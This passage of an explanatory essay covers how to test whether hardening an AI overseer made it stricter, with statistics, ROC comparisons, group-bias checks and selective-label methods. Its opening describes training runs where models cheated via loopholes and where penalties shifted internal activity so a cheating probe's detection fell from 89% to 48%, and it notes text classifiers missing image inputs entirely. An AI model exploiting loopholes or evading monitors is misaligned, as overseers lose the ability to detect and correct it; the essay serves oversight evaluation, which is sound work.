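In a few runs, though, false alarms did direct damage. In one, nearly all the flagged programs were honest. A few trivial programs that made no attempt at the problem were not penalised, so they earned more than honest attempts that had failed. Training favoured these trivial programs until the model stopped trying to solve the problems. Only 12 of 670 runs collapsed, and not all for this reason, but 40% of runs with the heaviest graded penalties did.

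Another run looked like a success because the model never cheated. At the start, the probe flagged about 60% of the model's answers, all of them honest. By the end it flagged almost none, because penalising those honest answers had changed the model's internal activity in ways that lowered the probe's scores. The probe caught 89% of test examples of cheating before the run but 48% after it, so later cheating would have been harder to detect.

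Discarding flagged answers is gentler on honest ones than penalising them, because an honest answer that is flagged gets no reward but isn't discouraged. In the medical task, Wong and colleagues combined this with easier questions and a probe so strict that it flagged 48% of honest answers. Cheating fell by 22 percentage points, to the level seen in training without the loophole, and accuracy was only 1.2 points lower than without a monitor.

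## How to test whether hardening made an overseer stricter

When Anthropic retrained its Fable 5 classifier, it published a catch rate but not how many more harmless requests the classifier flagged. Zhao and colleagues reported their hardened judge's accuracy but not which kind of error had become more common. An evaluator with access to an overseer's old and new versions can measure these changes by running a few thousand inputs through both. The difficult parts are choosing those inputs well and finding out whether the ones the overseer blocks should have been blocked.

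### Choosing the honest inputs

The evaluator should collect three sets of honest inputs before hardening starts. A random sample of ordinary traffic shows how many users the change will affect. A set of honest inputs that look manipulative, like the safe prompts in XSTest and OR-Bench, shows whether the overseer reacts to the wrong cues. A set of well-supported corrections, such as messages that cite a reliable source against a model's answer, shows whether the overseer has started rejecting corrections it should accept.

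Testing only on ordinary inputs can hide a drawback of hardening, as it did in Hazimeh and colleagues' tests, and the choice of honest inputs can even change which model looks better. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) measured how much more often two text classifiers blocked harmful inputs than harmless ones. With ordinary harmless inputs, the gap was 87 percentage points for the first classifier and 80 for the second. With harmless inputs that resembled harmful ones, the gaps were 22 and 71 points. An evaluator who used only ordinary inputs would have preferred the first classifier, which was far worse at telling the lookalikes from harmful inputs.

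The evaluator should vary how much support each correction has. Shapira and colleagues did this by telling models how often a source had been right before, and the models followed sources with better records more often. A hardened model may be working well if it ignores a source with a poor record, but if it also ignores a source with an excellent record, it has lost something useful.

Honest and manipulative test inputs should differ only in what the overseer is supposed to judge. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested 12 models on engineering problems, some of them physically impossible, such as a steel beam carrying more than its collapse load. The same program generated the solvable and the impossible problems. The stated load or speed alone predicted whether a problem was impossible at close to chance, with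 an area under the ROC curve of 0.48 to 0.57. In the researchers' earlier set of 30 pairs, the area was 0.94 to 1.00, so a model could have done well by using a single number.

Impossible problems aren't manipulation, but the solvable problems served as a control, as honest inputs do here. GPT-6-Luna rejected 19 of 20 impossible beam problems, almost as many as the best models. It also flagged 18 of the 38 solvable problems, while the other 11 models flagged none.

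Evaluators should choose the test inputs without using the old overseer's verdicts. Suppose an evaluator keeps only honest inputs that the old version accepted. Language models often change their verdict from one run to the next, so even an unchanged model would reject some of these inputs the second time. Every change would look like a new false alarm, because no input in the set could go from rejected to accepted. The builders should also keep the test inputs out of the training data, or the overseer may learn to accept only those inputs.

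### Counting the verdicts that changed

Next, the evaluator runs both versions on the same inputs, with the same instructions and settings. Suppose the old version rejects 100 of 2,000 honest inputs and the new one rejects 126, with 38 inputs newly rejected and 12 newly accepted. The net rise is 26 rejections, or 1.3 percentage points.

*McNemar's test* measures how easily chance could produce such a difference. It uses only the 50 inputs whose verdict changed. If the hardening had no effect on strictness, each of those changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. In n tosses, the difference between heads and tails has a standard deviation of √n, so

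z = (newly rejected − newly accepted) / √(newly rejected + newly accepted) = 26 / √50 = 3.7

Chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 4,000 tests. The 95% confidence interval for the rise runs from about 0.6 to 2.0 percentage points.

Testing both versions on the same inputs makes the test much more sensitive. With a separate sample of 2,000 inputs for each version, the same rejection rates would give a z of only 1.8, below the usual threshold of 1.96, because one sample might have contained more odd-looking inputs than the other. Human overseers remember what they have seen, so they need two matched sets of inputs, with half the people starting on each set.

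Random changes in a model's verdicts make a real effect harder to see. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave four small models 876 harmful prompts, five times each, at a setting meant to remove randomness. Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of the prompts still received different verdicts across the five runs. At the most random setting, the range was 13% to 24%. Some of these changes came from the model that graded the responses. The results may also differ for harmless prompts.

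The evaluator can measure this noise by running the old version twice. Random changes go in both directions about equally, so they don't create a false rise, but they do lower z. Adding 20 random changes in each direction to the example would leave the net rise at 26 but reduce z to 2.7. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends running each input several times and averaging the results. It advises against reducing the noise by changing the model's randomness setting, because this can also change the model's behaviour. After averaging, the evaluator compares the mean difference per input with its standard error instead of counting changed verdicts.

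The tester also has to decide what counts as a rejection. According to *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026), searching for stock phrases misses refusals in fine-tuned models, and the number missed depends on the model's style. Hardening can change that style, so what looks like a change in strictness might only be a change in wording. The same judge, preferably a model from a different family, should therefore grade the responses of both the original and the hardened overseer.

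A person who doesn't know which version gave which verdict should then read the changed cases. If 1% of ordinary traffic is manipulative, a sample of 2,000 inputs contains about 20 manipulative ones, so a few of the 38 new rejections may be correct.

McNemar's test applies only to the two versions being compared. A claim about a hardening method needs several training runs, because runs of the same method can produce very different models. For example, some of Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' resist-only models stopped answering questions altogether.

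### Comparing false alarms at the same catch rate

To find out why false alarms rose, the evaluator adds manipulative inputs, including kinds of attack that the hardening did not cover, and plots both versions' ROC curves. The evaluator then compares the new version's false-alarm rate with the old version's rate at a threshold low enough that it catches the same share of manipulative inputs as the new one.

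The overseer from the earlier example has a d' of 2, catches 69% of manipulative inputs and rejects 6.7% of honest ones. After hardening, it catches 84%. The old version could also have caught 84%, but it would have rejected 15.9% of honest inputs. The table shows three possible results for the new version.

| New false-alarm rate | Change from 6.7%, in points | Difference from 15.9%, in points | What the hardening did |
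|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0% | +2.3 | −6.9 | Improved discrimination and made the overseer readier to reject |
| 15.9% | +9.2 | 0 | Only lowered the threshold |
| 25.0% | +18.3 | +9.1 | Worsened discrimination and made the overseer readier to reject |

Honest users face more rejections in every row. In the 9.0% row, though, hardening added far fewer of these rejections than lowering the old version's threshold would have added for the same extra catches. In the 25.0% row, the builders would have done better to keep the old version and lower its threshold.

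The two curves can cross, with the new version better at a high catch rate and worse at a low one. The evaluator should compare the two versions at the catch rate the builders intend to use, rather than by the total area under each curve, which includes thresholds that nobody would choose.

Including manipulative inputs also helps the evaluator avoid reading too much into a low false-alarm rate, since an overseer that blocks nothing will have one too. When requests arrived as images, the two text classifiers in *0%, 45%, or 99%* blocked none of 200 harmless inputs, but they also blocked none of 100 harmful ones, because the images never reached them.

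### Overseers that answer only yes or no

An overseer that only accepts or rejects gives one point on the ROC graph for each version. Two points are enough if the new version catches more manipulation and raises fewer false alarms, or catches less and raises more. If both rates rise, the evaluator can't tell from two points whether the new version's point lies on the old curve. The evaluator can calculate d' to get an answer, but only by assuming that honest and manipulative scores have equal spread.

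One remedy is to ask the overseer for a rating, such as suspicion from 1 to 7. Higham and colleagues explain how to turn ratings into a curve. For an overseer, the shares of manipulative and honest inputs rated 7 give the first point, the shares rated 6 or 7 give the second, and so on down the scale. Straight lines join the points, so the area under the curve is a sum of trapezoids.

However, asking a different question can change the verdicts. In Yang and Wang's follow-up experiment, Opus 5 rejected every impossible design when asked only whether it was feasible, but accepted some of the same designs when asked for a full solution. An evaluator who uses ratings should therefore check that the inputs with high ratings are mostly the ones the overseer normally rejects.

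If a model gives its verdict without reasoning first, the evaluator may be able to read the probability it assigns to the word "reject". Miller recommends using such probabilities because they remove the randomness of a single answer. The evaluator also gets a graded score without asking the model another question. If the probability isn't available, the evaluator can use the share of rejections in ten runs as a rough score, but this only distinguishes among inputs whose verdict changes from run to run.

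For language models, the evaluator can also run the old version with stricter instructions. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts mostly change response bias, so several prompts should give several points near the old version's curve. If adding one sentence to the old version's prompt produces the same catch rate and false-alarm rate as hardening, then hardening has not improved discrimination on these tests.

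### How many inputs the test needs

Finding no false alarms in a small sample is weak evidence that the false-alarm rate is low. If the true rate were 1%, an evaluator would still see none in 300 honest inputs about 5% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. A clean result on 300 inputs shows only that the rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. For n inputs the limit is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 honest inputs without a false alarm.

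Detecting a small rise takes more. With separate samples for the two versions, each needs about

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

inputs, where p is the old false-alarm rate and q the new one. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. For a rise from 1% to 1.5%, n is about 7,700, or 15,400 inputs altogether.

If both versions judge the same inputs, the number depends on how many verdicts change. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, uses a standard formula that becomes

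N = 7.85 × [r + a − (r − a)²] / (r − a)²

where r is the share of inputs newly rejected and a the share newly accepted. If 0.6% are newly rejected and 0.1% newly accepted, the rate rises by the same half a point, but about 2,200 inputs are enough. With 1.0% and 0.5%, the test needs about 4,700. In 40 comparisons from a public ranking of language models, Kotawala found that using the same questions for both models cut the required number by a median factor of 2.15. Kotawala also warns about a tempting shortcut with common sample-size calculators, which in one example gives 515 questions when the correct number is 1,028.

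These formulas assume independent inputs. Five paraphrases of one request, or five messages from one conversation, are closer to one independent input than to five. Miller examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large, so the test was as precise as one with roughly 1,000 independent questions. An evaluator with grouped inputs should calculate the standard error from the groups.

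### Breaking the results down by group and subject

An average false-alarm rate can hide a large rise for a small group. Suppose the suspicion scores of honest inputs centre on 0 for most users but on 0.5 for one small group, because of how its members write. If the builders lower the threshold from 1.5 to 1.0, the false-alarm rate rises from 6.7% to 15.9% for most users and from 15.9% to 30.9% for the group.

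Toxicity filters, which flag abusive posts, have shown this kind of skew. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, which found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive. Davidson and colleagues found a similar bias that year in classifiers trained on five datasets.

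Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that a widely used toxicity model still scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average than standard American English. Ghimire stresses that applying a single, seemingly neutral threshold to these skewed scores leads to unequal treatment. The bias can also enter training through reward models. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, report that reward models were 4% less accurate on average at matching human preferences on African American Language.

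Detectors of AI-written text have made a similar mistake with people writing in a second language. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on human-written English essays. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the essays by non-native speakers, but very few of those by American schoolchildren. The detectors flagged predictable wording as machine-written, and people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably. These rates apply only to the detectors tested in 2023, so anyone using a newer one has to measure its error rate.

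Language models aren't always stricter with users from a particular group. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) asked two open models to complete sentences on sensitive subjects. Refusals rose when the user claimed to be Black, but fell almost to zero when the instruction was written in imitated African American or Singaporean English. The researchers wrote the imitations with a language model's help, so the result may not hold for real speakers. They also describe earlier work by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, in which three models withheld information more often from users whose short biographies suggested weaker English, less education or a foreign background.

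Because the direction of the effect varies, an evaluator has to measure how often the model refuses honest inputs and how often it lets manipulation through for each group. A model that refuses speakers of a dialect less often may also let more manipulation through when someone imitates that dialect. Rewriting the same honest inputs in different dialects lets the evaluator make paired comparisons between groups as well as between versions of the model.

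False-alarm rates can vary even more by topic than by group. Sharma and colleagues' constitutional classifiers added few refusals overall, but on technical chemistry questions their false-alarm rate was 1.50% for an easier set and 26.05% for a harder one.

A random sample of traffic usually contains too few inputs from small groups for these comparisons. A group that sends 5% of 2,000 inputs contributes only 100, and even if none of them causes a false alarm, the group's true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 3%. The evaluator should collect extra inputs from small groups and then weight the results to match real traffic. With 20 groups and a p-value threshold of 0.05, at least one group is likely to show a "significant" rise by chance, so the threshold for each group should be stricter, such as 0.0025.

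### What nobody learns about a blocked input

These tests require knowing which inputs are honest. In live traffic, the overseer's decisions often prevent anyone from finding that out. Banks, for example, can't tell how many of the payments they decline were honest.

This problem is called *selective labels*, a name that *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to 2017 work by Lakkaraju and colleagues. A related problem in medicine, *verification bias*, arises when doctors give the definitive test to only some patients, so nobody knows how many of the others were ill.

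The missing outcomes can outnumber the known ones. *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fraud model trained at eBay on 2.06 million payments with known outcomes and 3.91 million blocked payments without them. The paper uses a newer fraud score to estimate how risky each blocked payment was. When the model caught 80% of fraud by value, fraud made up 55% of the value it blocked, compared with 47% for the existing system. But these percentages can be calculated only for payments with known outcomes, so they can't show how many of the 3.91 million blocked payments were honest.

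Ignoring the gap can also make a new overseer look worse than it is. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat describes how the payment company Stripe retrained its fraud model a year after the first version and got much worse results. The first model had been blocking fraud all year, so much of that fraud was missing from the new data. Fraudsters had not changed enough to explain the worse results.

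An evaluator can avoid part of the problem by testing the new version in *shadow mode*, where its verdicts are recorded but the old version still makes the decisions. Inputs that only the new version would reject still go through, so the evaluator can learn their outcomes at no extra risk. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes such a trial of a monitor for an AI agent. On its first day, the monitor wrongly flagged repeated star ratings from about ten sources as made-up text. The developers corrected the rule before the monitor could act on its verdicts, and it raised no alarms in the next 26 days. Shadow mode can't show how manipulators will adapt to the new version, or whether the inputs that the old version blocks are honest.

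### Releasing a random share

Payment companies fill the remaining gap by letting a few blocked payments through at random. In Manapat's invented example, the overseer flags 100,000 of a million payments and releases 5% of those flagged.

| Payments | Number | Honest | Fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted normally | 900,000 | 890,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged but released at random | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
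| All flagged payments (estimate) | 100,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |

Each released payment stands for 20 flagged ones, which gives the last row. The catch rate is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%, and the false-alarm rate is 20,000 out of 910,000, or 2.2%. Allowing for sampling error, the false-alarm rate is between about 2.1% and 2.3%. Without the release, it could be anywhere from zero, if all the flagged payments were fraudulent, to 10.1%, if they were all honest. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) makes the general point that missing outcomes leave only a range of possible error rates.

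Measuring the false-alarm rate this way lets 4,000 frauds through. If each one costs a shop $90, as in the earlier example, the total loss is $360,000. Releasing 0.5% would cost a tenth as much and still narrow the estimate of the false-alarm rate to between about 1.8% and 2.6%.

Manapat's improved version releases more payments just above the threshold, where the overseer is least sure, and almost none with the highest scores. This suits a test of hardening because a slightly lower threshold mainly affects payments with scores near it. Each released payment counts as one divided by its chance of release, so a payment with a 20% chance counts as five, and one with a one-in-1,000 chance counts as 1,000. A single unexpected result among the highest-scoring payments can therefore distort the estimate.

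Adyen's *Control traffic* calls random release an industry standard. The company, which processes payments for shops, settles a very small random share of payments regardless of risk. It excludes those that are €2,000 or more, have been refused several times in a row or come from high-risk countries. These limits are prudent, but they mean Adyen can't use the sample to measure how often its system rejects honest customers in those countries.

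Insurers have the reverse problem, because they learn whether a claim was fraudulent only if they investigate it. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that investigating only the most suspicious claims can lead an insurer to learn the wrong signs of fraud, and recommends choosing claims partly at random. An evaluator who wants to count misses also has to audit some accepted inputs.

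### When release is too dangerous

Random release makes sense only if the manipulative inputs it lets through are acceptable. In the earlier example with a threshold of 1.0, the overseer rejects 1,655 of 10,000 inputs, and 84 of those are manipulative. Releasing a random 5% of the rejected inputs would let through about 83, including about 4 manipulative ones. In a spam filter, those would be four more advertisements, but if the overseer screens requests about making a pathogen more infectious, releasing even one manipulative request could be too many.

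Attackers could also exploit the lottery. If every attempt has a separate 5% chance of release, someone who submits the same request 50 times has a 92% chance of getting it through. The operator can make one random choice per user or per request instead, but a determined attacker can open new accounts and reword the request.

Where releasing blocked inputs is too dangerous, experts have to review a random share of them. They should also see some accepted inputs, and they shouldn't know the overseer's verdicts, so that they don't defer to it. Experts can only estimate whether an input was honest, because a toxicologist and a poisoner can write the same message. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) addresses a similar problem in predicting the recovery of neurological patients, since treatment decisions determine whose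 recovery is observed. It evaluates patients whose outcomes are certain separately from those for whom it has only experts' guesses. An audit of an overseer should likewise separate inputs known to be honest or manipulative from those that experts only judged to be so.

The evaluator can estimate how often the experts are wrong by giving them cases with known answers, such as attacks written by the company's own testers and requests from professionals it has verified. Suppose the experts misjudge 10% of each kind and call 74% of the blocked inputs honest. If h is the true honest share, then 0.9h + 0.1(1 − h) = 0.74, so h is 80%. This correction works only if the known cases are about as hard to judge as the blocked inputs.

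### Why appeals can't replace a random sample

Appeals are easy to collect and good for discovering unexpected kinds of mistake, but they are a poor way to count mistakes. Suppose an overseer rejects 1,000 honest and 1,000 manipulative inputs, and that 10% of honest users appeal but only 1% of manipulators do. Honest users then make 100 of the 110 appeals. If every appeal decision is correct, 91% of appeals succeed, although only half of the rejections were wrong.

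Few appeals can also mean that people have given up or, as in Michigan, never knew about the rejection. Javelin's *Overcoming False Positives*, an older survey report, found, for example, that 32% of cardholders whose payment was declined stopped shopping with the merchant. The report's sponsor, Riskified, sells fraud prevention, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

People who write the language poorly, or who have no time to fill in a form, may be more likely to trigger a false alarm and less likely to contest it. If one group appeals 20% of its false alarms and another appeals 5%, counting appeals will make false alarms look four times as common in the first group, even when both groups have the same number. The evaluator should therefore review a random sample of rejections that nobody appealed, separately for each group.

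### Reading the result

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that hardening left the overseer no stricter. If 3 of 300 honest inputs are newly rejected and 2 newly accepted, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the rejection rate runs from a fall of about 1.1 percentage points to a rise of about 1.8. A company that would object to a one-point rise needs a larger test.

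When false alarms have clearly risen, the evaluator can calculate how many more honest inputs the new version rejects for each extra manipulative input it catches. Suppose the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic rises by 1.3 percentage points, as in the example of 2,000 inputs, and the catch rate rises by 10 points. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are manipulative, the new version catches 10 more of them and rejects about 129 more honest inputs. That is about 13 honest inputs rejected per extra catch, or somewhere between 6 and 20 given the uncertainty about false alarms.

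The hardening is worthwhile if a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it is only five times as bad. Even when it is worthwhile, lowering the old version's threshold might have worked as well with fewer false alarms. If that would have caught the same 10 inputs while rejecting only 60 more honest ones, the hardening caused another 69 false alarms without catching anything extra.
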